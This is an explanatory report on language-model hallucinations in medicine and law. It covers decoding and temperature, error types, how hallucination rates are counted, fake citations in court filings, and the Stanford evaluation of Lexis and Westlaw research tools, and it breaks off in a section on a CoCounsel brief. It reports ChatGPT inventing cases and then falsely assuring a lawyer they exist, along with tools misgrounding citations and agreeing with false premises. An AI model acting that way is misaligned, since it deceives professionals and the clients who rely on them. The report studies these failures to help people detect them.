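# Reducing Harmful Hallucinations in Medicine and Law While Preserving Creative Generation in Language Models

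## What a hallucination is, and what creative writing asks of the same model

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do a growing number of tools that draft court papers and patient notes. The models write fluently whether or not the content is true. A hallucination is fluent output, presented as true, that is false or that its source does not support.

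Suppose a lawyer asks one such model for the leading cases on whether a landlord may keep a tenant's deposit after a flood, and a novelist asks it for a short story about a trial over a flooded flat. The model might invent the same case, word for word, in both answers, with plausible parties, a plausible judge and a plausible ruling. That suits the novelist, who asked for fiction, but it means the answer to the lawyer has failed. The more convincing the case looks, the worse the failure is, because the lawyer is less likely to check it.

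Whether an invention counts as a hallucination depends largely on whether it is presented as true, so the answer can change within a conversation. If a novelist working on a story with the model asks how long a real tenant has to file an appeal, an invented deadline is a hallucination, even though it would be acceptable in the story. *The Promethean Dilemma of AI at the Intersection of Hallucination and Creativity*, a column in Communications of the ACM, bases the acceptable amount of invention on how objective the request is and how much novelty it needs. A list of capital cities leaves no room for invention, a poem leaves a great deal, and computer code falls somewhere between because a solution can be original but must still pass its tests.

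### One token at a time

Language models write one token at a time, and a token is a word or a piece of a word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for". The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. In their simplified example "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program picks one token, say "all", adds it to the text and runs the model on the longer text to get new probabilities. It repeats these steps until it picks a token that marks the end, whether the model is writing a citation or a ghost story.

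The formula is the softmax, here with the setting called temperature, written τ:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

Here $u_i$ is the score of token $i$, $p_i$ is its probability, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them add up to one. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between scores, so the leading token gets a larger share of the probability, while a temperature above 1 narrows the gaps and makes unlikely tokens more probable.

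A medical case shows how this affects accuracy. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) reprints a question about a woman who is 28 weeks pregnant and has suspected Lyme disease. The model recommended tetracycline, but amoxicillin is the safe and effective choice in pregnancy. Suppose a model is about to write the drug's name and only three words are possible, with the following made-up scores.

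| Next word | Score | Probability at τ = 1 | Probability at τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| tetracycline | 2 | 66.5% | 86.7% |
| amoxicillin | 1 | 24.5% | 11.7% |
| aspirin | 0 | 9.0% | 1.6% |

At τ = 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and each word's probability is its exponential divided by their total, 11.11. At τ = 0.5 the scores double to 4, 2 and 0, the exponentials become 54.60, 7.39 and 1, and the top word's share grows. Lowering the temperature nearly eliminated the absurd answer, which is why people use a low setting for factual work, but it also halved the chance of the right answer. As τ approaches zero, the probability of "tetracycline" approaches 100%. The formula is undefined at zero, so software treats a setting of zero as an instruction to pick the top-scoring token every time, a method called greedy decoding. At that setting, this model recommends the wrong drug to every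 such patient.

A wrong word can get the top score because of how models are trained. In the first and largest stage, developers adjust the model to raise the probability of each next word in a huge collection of text, so the "correct" word is whichever one the writer used. If most passages about treating Lyme disease concern patients who are not pregnant, a model can learn the common continuation and apply it to a pregnant patient. Legal citations are vulnerable for a different reason. They follow a rigid format of two names, a volume, a reporter, a page and a year, so a model can choose a likely continuation at every step and still produce a citation that matches no case. Later stages of training push models toward helpful and accurate answers, but OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that common ways of scoring models reward a lucky guess over "I don't know".

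A wrong token also affects those that follow, because the model predicts each new token from the text so far. Once it has written the name of a non-existent case, it is likely to add a matching court, date and holding. The survey *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) describes this spread of early errors under greedy decoding, and warns that low temperatures can reinforce a false association from training. The fabricated text is often internally consistent, which makes it harder to catch.

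Experiments support the suspicion that temperature is a poor control for truth. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested 35 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on documents that software had generated from a database, so the right answer to every question was known. Temperature zero gave the best overall accuracy in roughly 60% of cases, but when questions asked about people or details that appeared nowhere in the documents, most of the models made up answers less often at higher temperatures. In *MemoReason* (2026), temperature made almost no difference to one small model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, which answered 69.67% of factual questions correctly at temperature zero and 69.42% at 0.5. In *Can Hallucinations Help?* (2025), however, an older small model, Llama-3.1-8B, wrote descriptions of molecules that became less factually consistent as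 the temperature rose from 0.1 to 0.9. Free description gives random sampling more chances to introduce an error than a short answer does, which may explain the difference, but nobody has tested this across the three set-ups.

Lowering the temperature has a drawback for novelists. Jurafsky and Martin note that greedy decoding produces generic and often repetitive text, and that for most tasks people prefer text with some randomness in word choice. A single low temperature for all users would therefore make stories less varied, while improving accuracy only slightly and, for some models and questions, reducing it.

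### Four kinds of error

In *Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Brunello (2026) reviews the competing definitions of hallucination and concludes that the field still lacks a clear, measurable one. For medicine and law, it helps to check separately whether a statement is true and whether the material at hand supports it.

A factual error fails the first check because it contradicts the world. The tetracycline recommendation is a medical example. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) gives a legal example, in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, invented a statutory provision.

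A faithfulness error contradicts or goes beyond the material the model received. Kim and colleagues reprint a transcript in which a speaker recalled falling ill with a virus around 2001, and the transcription software added that the speaker took "Hyperactivated Antibiotics", which nobody had said. No such drug exists, so the line is also a factual error. In law, an example would be a summary that lists a tenant's notice period as 60 days when the lease given to the model provides for 30.

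An output can be factually correct without being faithful to its source, and vice versa. If a clinical note records that a patient smokes when smoking never came up in the consultation, that is a faithfulness error even if the patient does smoke, because the doctor who signs the note has no basis for the entry. A model can also summarise a twenty-year-old treatment guideline faithfully and give advice that is now wrong.

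Misgrounding means citing a real source for something that is not in it. Magesh and colleagues give the example of a statement that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, which was true when they wrote, with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. A medical equivalent would be the correct advice that amoxicillin is safe in pregnancy with a citation to a paper on asthma inhalers. This error matters most in tools that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which search a document collection and have the model answer from the results. Their links usually open real documents, so only a person who reads the cited document will notice the problem.

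An omission leaves out something important that was in the source, so it can occur even when every sentence in the output is true. For example, a discharge summary might leave out the patient's penicillin allergy, or a research memo might set out the test from one Supreme Court decision but skip the later decision, also in the file, that overruled it. Counting only false statements would miss these errors and favor models that write less. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Drafting Emergency Department Discharge Summaries*, an early test on 100 emergency visits, counted inaccuracies, hallucinations and omissions separately.

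### What a hallucination rate counts

A percentage of hallucinations means little without its unit. Some researchers count answers that contain any error, some count sentences, and some break each answer into claims, meaning single checkable statements, and count those. Suppose a model gets 2% of its claims wrong and that errors strike claims independently. The chance that a passage of $n$ claims contains at least one error is then

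$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^n$$

The same model makes an error in about 4% of sentences that contain two claims, about 18% of answers that contain ten, and about 55% of answers that contain forty.

Real errors are not spread so evenly across responses, so an error rate per claim cannot simply be converted into a rate per response. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it published both rates for answers to ordinary ChatGPT traffic with web browsing on. For the older model o3, 12.7% of claims were incorrect and 22.0% of responses had at least one major incorrect claim. For gpt-5-thinking, the figures were 4.5% and 4.8%. The error rate of o3 was a little under three times its successor's when measured by claim, but more than four and a half times when measured by response. If errors were independent, about 70% of o3's responses would contain an error of some sort, given some nine claims in each.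 The published 22.0% is far lower partly because it excludes minor errors, and perhaps also because errors cluster in a few bad answers.

Hallucination rates are easy to misread when the unit is unclear. On December 11, 2025, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported a "hallucination rate" below 1% for the new GPT-5.2 Thinking with browsing in five fields, including legal and regulatory questions, in a sentence that does not state the unit. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), published the same day, reported that 93.9% of ChatGPT answers with search had no errors, so about 6% had at least one. The announcement notes that error rates per claim are far lower than rates per response, because most responses contain many claims, so the two figures do not show that the model is six times safer on law than on everything else.

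A hallucination rate also depends on what goes into the total. On a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined to answer the remaining 52%, which is called abstention. The error rate is 26% of all questions or 54% of the questions the model answered, and both figures are correct. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for studies of medical summarisation, cites published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Ranking models by figures like these requires first knowing what each study counted.

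### Two kinds of creativity

"Creative" needs splitting up too, because a change to a model can affect one sort of creative work and leave another alone.

Divergent creativity is the production of many different or unusual ideas. In the classic psychological test, people list as many uses as they can for an ordinary object such as a brick. Scorers count the ideas, sort them into categories to see how varied they are, and check how rarely other people came up with each one. With language models, researchers can collect many answers to one prompt and use software to measure how much they differ in wording or meaning. A stream of random words would score high on variety, so a good test also includes a check that the ideas make sense.

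Convergent creativity means producing a solution that works and meets the constraints. The measure is success, such as whether a program passes its tests or whether someone finds the one word that goes with "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake" ("cheese"). Where no automatic check exists, human judges or another model can grade the work against a list of requirements.

The novelist's request calls for both divergent and convergent work. The divergent part is coming up with twenty different disputes over a flooded flat that might end up in court. The convergent part is choosing one and writing it within 1,500 words, so that the verdict follows from the evidence and the witness who left in the second scene does not testify in the fourth. A model that has become more careful about facts might get better at the convergent part and worse at the divergent part, and a single score for "creativity" would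 not show this. Whether invention and error have a common cause inside the model is a separate question that requires experiments on its internal parts.

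## Invented case citations in court filings

Lawyers have cited invented precedents in court filings many times. The first widely known instance was in New York in 2023, and judges still cite that case when they explain why they are fining others.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca asked the federal court to dismiss the claim because Mata had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had suspended the deadline. Schwartz normally practised in state courts, and his firm's research subscription gave him limited access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT, which he thought was a "super search engine".

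Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) sets out the prompts Schwartz gave ChatGPT. He first told it to argue that bankruptcy pauses the deadline, and it gave a general discussion that reached the conclusion he wanted without citing any case. He then asked for supporting case law, for specific holdings in federal cases, and for "more cases", and ChatGPT made the cases up. Each of these later requests was worded as if the cases existed, and a list of cases is the most likely continuation of such a request, whether or not any exist.

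Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed and filed the document on March 1, 2023. LoDuca read it for style but checked none of the citations. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases, and named seven of them. Schwartz and LoDuca did not withdraw anything. Judge Castel also searched for the cases, could not find several of them, and in April ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca's response included excerpts from six decisions that ChatGPT had invented.

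One of the six invented cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, had a docket number, an official-looking page reference and the names of three real judges, but its text was incoherent. It began as a claim over the death of George Varghese and turned into a claim by Anish Varghese, who had missed a flight because of overbooking. Another of the six, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cited itself as a precedent. Castel thought that reading just the opening passages of *Varghese* would have exposed it as fake. Newer models write more coherent prose, so incoherence is probably a less reliable sign of an invented case now.

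Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. It replied that the case "does indeed exist" and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main American legal databases. This reply couldn't verify the case because the model had produced both the same way.

Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but he objected that a lawyer who signs a filing vouches for it, and that a fake opinion is not "existing law" on which anyone can base an argument. Because he had raised the question of sanctions himself, he also had to find bad faith, which required more than sloppy research. He found that LoDuca had acted in bad faith by swearing to the truth of papers without making any inquiry and by lying about a vacation to get more time. Schwartz had done so by keeping quiet after he looked for *Varghese* and failed to find it. On June 22 Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty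 on the two lawyers and their firm jointly, and ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

### Counting the decisions

In April 2025 Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, noticed how little data there was on court filings with invented citations and started a public database of court decisions about them. The database held 121 cases when beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases* quoted its introduction. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* put the total at 129 cases from 12 countries, after Charlotin had added more than 30 in May 2025 alone. On May 17, 2026, the database's own page, *AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin), listed 1,455. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), published in the ABA Journal on November 23, gives the latest total, 2,334.

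Part of that growth comes from Charlotin adding older decisions, but the number of decisions per year has also risen steeply. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database in October 2026 and counted the American entries that involve a lawyer. There were 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to that point. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of all 1,492 American entries, or 59%, and lawyers for 587, or 39%. The few others include expert witnesses, prosecutors and judges. Nobody knows how many filings each group drafts with AI, so these shares do not show that lawyers are more careful.

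Charlotin's page gives no totals across the database for each kind of error. He labels the errors in an entry as fabricated cases, false quotations or misrepresented cases, and Pfefferkorn notes in an analysis for Stanford that Charlotin also has a label for cases that later law has overtaken. The entry for *Mata* lists ten fabrications, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations. The headline number counts decisions rather than errors, so these eighteen errors add only one to it.

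The database generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, and discussed the matter more than in passing. (Charlotin makes exceptions for some decisions where nobody confirmed the use of AI.) It therefore omits errors that nobody noticed and most of those that lawyers quietly fixed. It also can't be used to rank AI products. Vaquill found that 466 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers list the tool only as "Implied" or "Unidentified".

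The larger gap is that nobody knows the total number of AI-assisted filings. A count of 2,334 would be small against ten million such filings and alarming against fifty thousand. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of the references from 2025 alone were hallucinated. An audit like that can yield a rate because it also includes valid references. Doing the same for American court filings would be hard. Federal filings are in one system, but most cases go to state courts, which have no equivalent, as Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

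The quarterly count may have peaked. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the decline to better models and tools, and does not regard hallucinated filings as a major problem overall. That may well be right, but cases are still being added to the recent quarters. The database grew by 150 between October 10 and November 23, more than the fourth-quarter total, so at least 33 of the additions belong to earlier quarters. A shift from invented cases to misdescribed ones would also lower the count, because opponents and judges notice misdescriptions less often.

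### Three cases from 2026

In October 2026 the High Court in London ruled on a challenge to the prosecution of a 14-year-old boy for an offence he allegedly committed at 11. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) reports the judgment. The boy's solicitors had asked the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), the public prosecutor in England and Wales, to reconsider the charge. In April a senior prosecutor decided to continue, and the written record of that decision referred three times to a nonexistent case, *R v J* [2024] EWCA Crim 3529. A Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later, and the citation stood until the CPS disclosed the record to the boy's lawyers in October.

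The Guardian understands that the reference came from an AI answer generated during an internet search, so the prosecutor may never have opened a chatbot. She said she had meant a different, real decision from 15 years earlier, according to *Прецедент, якого не існує* (2026) in the Ukrainian legal news outlet Закон і Бізнес. The judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that the error did not affect the outcome.

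*CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reported that this was the second such episode at the CPS within the year. In the earlier one, an appeal against extradition to Romania, the CPS's grounds of opposition cited two invented authorities. A junior barrister repeated them in a second document. *CPS caught using fake AI cases in High Court* (Legal Cheek, 2026) reports that nobody spotted them when the court considered whether to allow the appeal to proceed. The CPS told the judge that the "operative cause was human error in the failure to verify" (Legal Futures, *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court*).

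In *Capital Standard, LLC v. U.S. Bank National Association*, a Florida appeal, most of the errors were misgrounding, meaning real cases cited for claims they do not support. Judge Rothstein-Youakim (2026) describes how a lawyer replaced his opening brief because of "critical issues" and filed a new one with at least 31 hallucinations. The lawyer cited a two-page ruling on whether a complaint was adequate as authority on how a party ratifies a transaction, and a case about whether a houseboat qualified for a homestead exemption as authority on the rights of good-faith buyers. After the bank's lawyers pointed out two of the misused cases, his reply brief added 15 more hallucinations, including an entirely fake case, *Board of Regents v. Wilson*, bringing the total to at least 46.

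In January 2026 the court ordered the lawyer to file every case he had cited, with the supporting passage highlighted. He responded more than a month later, two and a half years after *Mata*, and wrote that he had not fully appreciated that AI tools could produce false citations. The court fined him $1,500, made him pay the bank's legal fees for answering the brief, and referred him to the Florida Bar.

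In both English cases and in Florida, the judges did not rely on the false citations in their rulings. The documented harm is therefore wasted time and money. Wrong judgments are absent from the record partly because a judge who relied on a false citation without noticing would have had no reason to write about it.

*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case in which a lawyer's filing contained made-up quotations even though he chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. The firm also had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. When the lawyer learned that the quotations were made up, he removed the quotation marks but kept his mistaken descriptions of the cases. In November 2026 the court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally and did not penalize the firm.

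### Penalties and the duty to verify

American courts punish these filings unevenly. Vaquill found a median penalty of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204 among the lawyer entries with a dollar figure, though these figures mix fines with awards of the other side's legal fees. In a decision that Rothstein-Youakim cites, an Oregon appeals court charged $500 per false citation and $1,000 per false quotation or misstatement of the law. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a case in which the Seventh Circuit only urged care, although a dissenting judge thought the brief deserved sanctions. In August 2026 a California appeals court ordered a couple who had represented themselves to pay their opponents' fees, according to California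 Courts Newsroom's *C.A. Says Pro Pers Must Pay Sanctions for Fake AI-Generated Citations* (2026).

Candor often leads to a lighter sanction. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and told her that the sanction would probably have been lighter had she been more forthcoming. It is hard to tell whether sanctions deter others. The number of cases rose for more than two years after *Mata* despite the publicity, and Charlotin attributes the recent fall to better software.

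The penalties rest on a duty that predates chatbots. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal claims are supported by existing law or by a serious argument for changing it. The rule applies whatever research tool the signer used. Products sold to lawyers can also get cases wrong, as happened in *United States v. Farris*.

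The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026), No. SC2026-0673, took effect on June 15, 2026. It requires everyone who signs a filing, including people without a lawyer, to represent that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". Judges may respond to a breach with anything from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. The court also barred local courts from requiring people to disclose their use of AI, which several had begun to do in differing terms. The new rule seems better than a disclosure requirement because it addresses whether the citations are right rather than how someone wrote the brief. It applies equally to a lawyer who copied a bad citation from an old memo.

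Rothstein-Youakim's opinion suggests that "accurately cited" requires more than a correct name and page number, although the phrase could be read that narrowly. The opinion treats the amendment as making an existing duty more explicit, and most of the citations in the case led to real decisions that did not support the argument.

### What a citation lookup can catch

Checking whether a case exists is easy to automate. The Free Law Project, a nonprofit that runs the free court archive CourtListener, has a lookup page where users can paste in a citation to find the case. Its programming interface can check a whole brief, matching each citation against a database of more than 18 million and flagging those it cannot find. There are also commercial checkers, including one built by Charlotin.

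This test needs some care, because the volume and page in an invented citation can happen to match a real case. The invented *Petersen v. Iran Air* carried the citation 905 F. Supp. 2d 121, which belongs to *United States v. ISS Marine Services*. Software that checks only whether a case exists at that citation would accept it, so the name has to match too. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis have both occasionally linked a fake case to the real one at the same citation. Both services also briefly loaded the full text of *Varghese* in 2023, because Castel had attached it to his ruling as an exhibit.

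A failed search does not prove that a case is invented, because the collection may be missing a genuine decision. When Schwartz could not find *Varghese*, he supposed that it might be unpublished. A failed search is still a reason to find the decision elsewhere or drop the citation.

| Error | Example | What a lookup finds |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | *Varghese*, 925 F.3d 1339 | No case of that name at that citation |
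| Invented name on a real citation | *Petersen*, 905 F. Supp. 2d 121 | A different case, so someone must compare the names |
| False quotation from a real case | The quotations in *Leiske v. Kidd* | The real case, with no warning |
| Real case misdescribed | The houseboat ruling in Florida | The real case, with no warning |
| Real case that a later court overturned | A precedent that is no longer good law | The real case, with no warning |

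Other tools can help with some of the lower rows. Searching the text of the opinion will expose a false quotation, and a citator, which tracks how later courts have treated a decision, will usually show if the decision is no longer good law. For a misdescribed case, Hicks recommends a careful read. A lookup would have flagged *Board of Regents v. Wilson* in the Florida appeal but missed at least the 31 errors in the amended opening brief, because those errors involve real cases.

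The Ninth Circuit wrote in *Lnu v. Blanche*, in a passage Rothstein-Youakim quotes, that such inaccuracies may be more dangerous to the profession than invented cases because they are harder to spot from the brief alone. The Free Law Project lets AI assistants search CourtListener while they draft, so they can cite cases they have found instead of guessing, but the lawyer must still read each case.

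## The Stanford test of Lexis and Westlaw research tools

Between October 2023 and January 2024, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, released chatbots that search the companies' legal collections before answering. Both companies advertised the search as a remedy for invented cases, and LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh and colleagues, of Stanford and Yale, tested three of these products in spring 2024. They posted the results as a preprint that year and published them in the Journal of Empirical Legal Studies in 2025. All three products hallucinated in more than one in six answers.

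### How a tool searches before it answers

The products use retrieval-augmented generation. Neither company publishes much about its system, so the steps below describe the general design, using one question from the study as an example: "When does the undue burden standard apply in abortion cases?" The US Supreme Court adopted that standard in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* in 1992 and abandoned it in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* in 2022, so the correct answer is that it no longer applies under the federal Constitution.

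Before anyone asks a question, software indexes the collection by splitting every opinion, statute and article into passages and turning each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers computed so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Errors can start at this stage, because the tool can't find a document that is missing from the collection, and a passage from *Casey* won't show that a later court overruled the case unless the developers attach that information.

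When the question arrives, the system computes an embedding for it too and searches for the passages closest to it. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

$$\text{similarity}(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}$$

Here $q$ is the question's embedding and $d$ is a passage's. The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products, and the bottom corrects for their lengths. A score near 1 means a close match. Many systems combine this with an ordinary keyword search. In law, a passage that closely matches the question's wording may still be poor authority. Judges applied the undue burden standard for thirty years, so the collection contains many passages that fit the question well but state law that is no longer in force.

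The system then ranks the candidates and keeps a few. A good ranking for lawyers would take account of the court, the date and whether the decision still stands. If the ranking relies mostly on similarity, it may put a 2016 appeals court ruling above *Dobbs*, or drop *Dobbs*.

Next, the program adds the surviving passages to the model's prompt with the question, so the model can consult them instead of relying only on what it learned in training. The program often adds excerpts rather than whole opinions. An excerpt that stops just before the court rejects an argument can give the impression that the court accepted it.

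Finally, the model writes the answer, with links to the documents. The passages make the model more likely to write an answer that agrees with them, but don't guarantee it. If most of its training text treats the undue burden standard as current, the model may follow that text instead of the passage in its prompt. It can also link a claim to a document that doesn't support it.

Two of the products got this question wrong. In a trial run before the study, Lexis+ AI presented the standard as current law and linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real decision that no court has overturned but which describes *Casey*. Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters product, made the same mistake while citing three articles that all discuss the reversal of *Casey*, including one with "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title. The tool's search had found suitable documents, so the failure came later,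 either in choosing the excerpts or in writing the answer.

### 202 questions, graded by hand

Magesh and colleagues deposited their questions in a public registry on March 22, 2024, before running the evaluation. This practice, called preregistration, stopped them from choosing questions after seeing which ones the tools failed. The one exception was the undue burden question, which they had already tried. They reworded a few questions during the test to get more factual answers, but excluding those questions made little difference to the hallucination rates.

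Of the 202 questions, 80 covered general legal research, including 20 from a bar exam preparation book. Another 70 had answers that depended on place or time. For example, one asked whether employers in the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals region that includes Kentucky and Ohio, must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The remaining 22 contained a false premise. One asked for a case holding that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have reached someone's solar panels.

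People with legal training graded every answer. They first marked it correct, incorrect or a refusal, and any factual error made the whole answer incorrect. They then checked whether the sources cited in a correct answer supported its key claims. An answer counted as accurate if it was correct and its sources supported those claims. It counted as hallucinated if it was incorrect or cited sources that didn't support its key claims, and as incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave correct information without citing a source.

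A fourth grader, who had not seen the original grades, marked 48 of the answers again and agreed on 85.4% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck, was 0.77:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The two published figures imply a $p_e$ of about 37%, so the graders agreed far more often than expected by chance, though they disagreed on about one answer in seven.

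| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% | 175 |

These rates are percentages of whole answers. With 202 questions, sampling error alone is about five percentage points either way for a rate of 17%, and between six and seven for a rate of 33%.

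Ask Practical Law AI had a hallucination rate similar to that of Lexis+ AI only because it so often failed to give a complete answer. It searches only articles written by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers, and many of the questions called for cases or statutes. Excluding incomplete answers, Lexis+ AI hallucinated about 21% of the time, Westlaw 44% and Ask Practical Law AI nearly half.

Westlaw's answers were longer, which gave them more room for error. If Lexis+ AI's answers had been as long, with errors occurring independently and at the same rate per word, its hallucination rate would have risen from 17% to about 26%. Length can therefore explain about half of the gap between the two products, and the rest probably reflects a real difference in quality.

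For comparison, the researchers ran GPT-4 with no documents to search. It hallucinated more often than any of the three products. But when Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI gave direct answers, those answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. The comparison is slightly unfair to GPT-4 because it had instructions not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which discouraged it from declining to answer.

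The questions were deliberately hard, and nobody outside the companies knows what lawyers usually ask, so the percentages can't be treated as the error rate for everyday legal research. But the tools made errors in every category, including bar exam questions, which refutes the claim that searching for sources before answering had solved the problem of hallucination.

### A fictional judge and a misread passage

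The researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It named and linked to *Luther v. Locke*, a real 2010 order from a federal court in Virginia. Judge Brinkema wrote that order, and later courts have hardly cited it. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the search retrieved it because its embedding resembled that of the judge's name: the order used the word "judge" nine times and had a plaintiff called William Luther. The model then wrote an answer that fitted both the question and the irrelevant document. A citation lookup would not have caught the error, since the case exists.

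Westlaw's error about the online game *Second Life* came from a relevant document. The tool's answer was that the court in *Bragg v. Linden Research* had recognized players' full intellectual property rights in the digital content they created. In the cited passage, the court was only describing an announcement by Linden, the company being sued, as part of the facts of the case. A lawyer who relied on the answer would have presented Linden's marketing as a judicial ruling.

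The two mistakes fit a wider difference between the products. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers and 20% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors, such as misreading a relevant passage, contributed to 28% of Lexis+ AI's and 61% of Westlaw's. An answer could have several causes, and the researchers had to infer them because they could see which documents each tool retrieved but not which excerpts reached the model. If their inferences are right, Lexis+ AI would have benefited more from a better search engine, and Westlaw from a model that made fewer reasoning errors.

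Sycophancy, or agreement with a user's mistaken premise, contributed to at most 6% of any tool's hallucinated answers. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw often corrected false premises, and accuracy was highest on false-premise questions. The grading raised accuracy slightly on these questions, because a tool also got credit for reporting that it had found no relevant source.

Westlaw's tool several times stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that the tool added citations after writing the text and suppressed any case that its citator had flagged as bad law. If so, this safeguard left the bad rule in the answer but removed the link that would have shown readers that it was overruled.

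### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, tested Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, the Thomson Reuters product that searches case law. Critics objected that it had tested the wrong product. This was a fair criticism of the comparison with Lexis+ AI, but Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. The company granted access after the results came out, and the researchers ran the same questions on the Westlaw tool in late May. It gave about twice as many accurate answers and about twice as many hallucinated answers as Ask Practical Law AI.

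Both companies also disputed the findings, according to LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026). Thomson Reuters said its internal tests showed a lower hallucination rate. Legal AI World, a blog that LLRX quotes, points out that the companies relied on unpublished internal data.

Part of the disagreement is about what "hallucination" means. One Thomson Reuters executive seemed to use it only for invented cases, statutes and regulations, while another applied it to any answer that sounds plausible but is completely false. Under the narrow definition, most of the hallucinations the study reports would not count. In nineteen of the twenty errors that Magesh and colleagues describe in detail, the tool misstated or misapplied real law, and in the other it invented a paragraph of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure.

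LexisNexis's promise covers only "linked" citations. It guarantees that each link opens a real document, but not that the document supports the sentence beside it. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could keep this promise by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in response to every question. LexisNexis later explained that "our promise is not perfection", only that the linked citations are free of hallucinations. The researchers' broader definition of hallucination suits lawyers better, because a lawyer cites a case for what it held. But it is strict in borderline cases, since the graders counted a citation to an overruled case as misgrounding even where a lawyer might have found the case a useful place to start.

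The 17% and 33% error rates come from software tested in spring 2024, so they shouldn't be read as the error rates of the tools lawyers use now. LexisNexis released a second generation of Lexis+ AI soon after the test and its Protégé assistant in January 2025, and Thomson Reuters launched CoCounsel Legal in August 2025. Westlaw's tool in the study appeared to run on GPT-4, which newer models have since surpassed.

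### A CoCounsel brief in the Sixth Circuit

A criminal appeal shows that the same types of error persisted in a newer product. In the Sixth Circuit case *United States v. Farris* (2026), court-appointed lawyer Steven Howe challenged an increase in John Farris's sentence for leading others in drug trafficking. Howe had a staff member upload the trial court's documents to CoCounsel, which his office had acquired in August 2025, and used it to draft the opening brief. He then worked on the draft for six hours, and produced the reply brief the same way. The judges became suspicious when they saw that the file he submitted was named "CoCounsel Skill Results".

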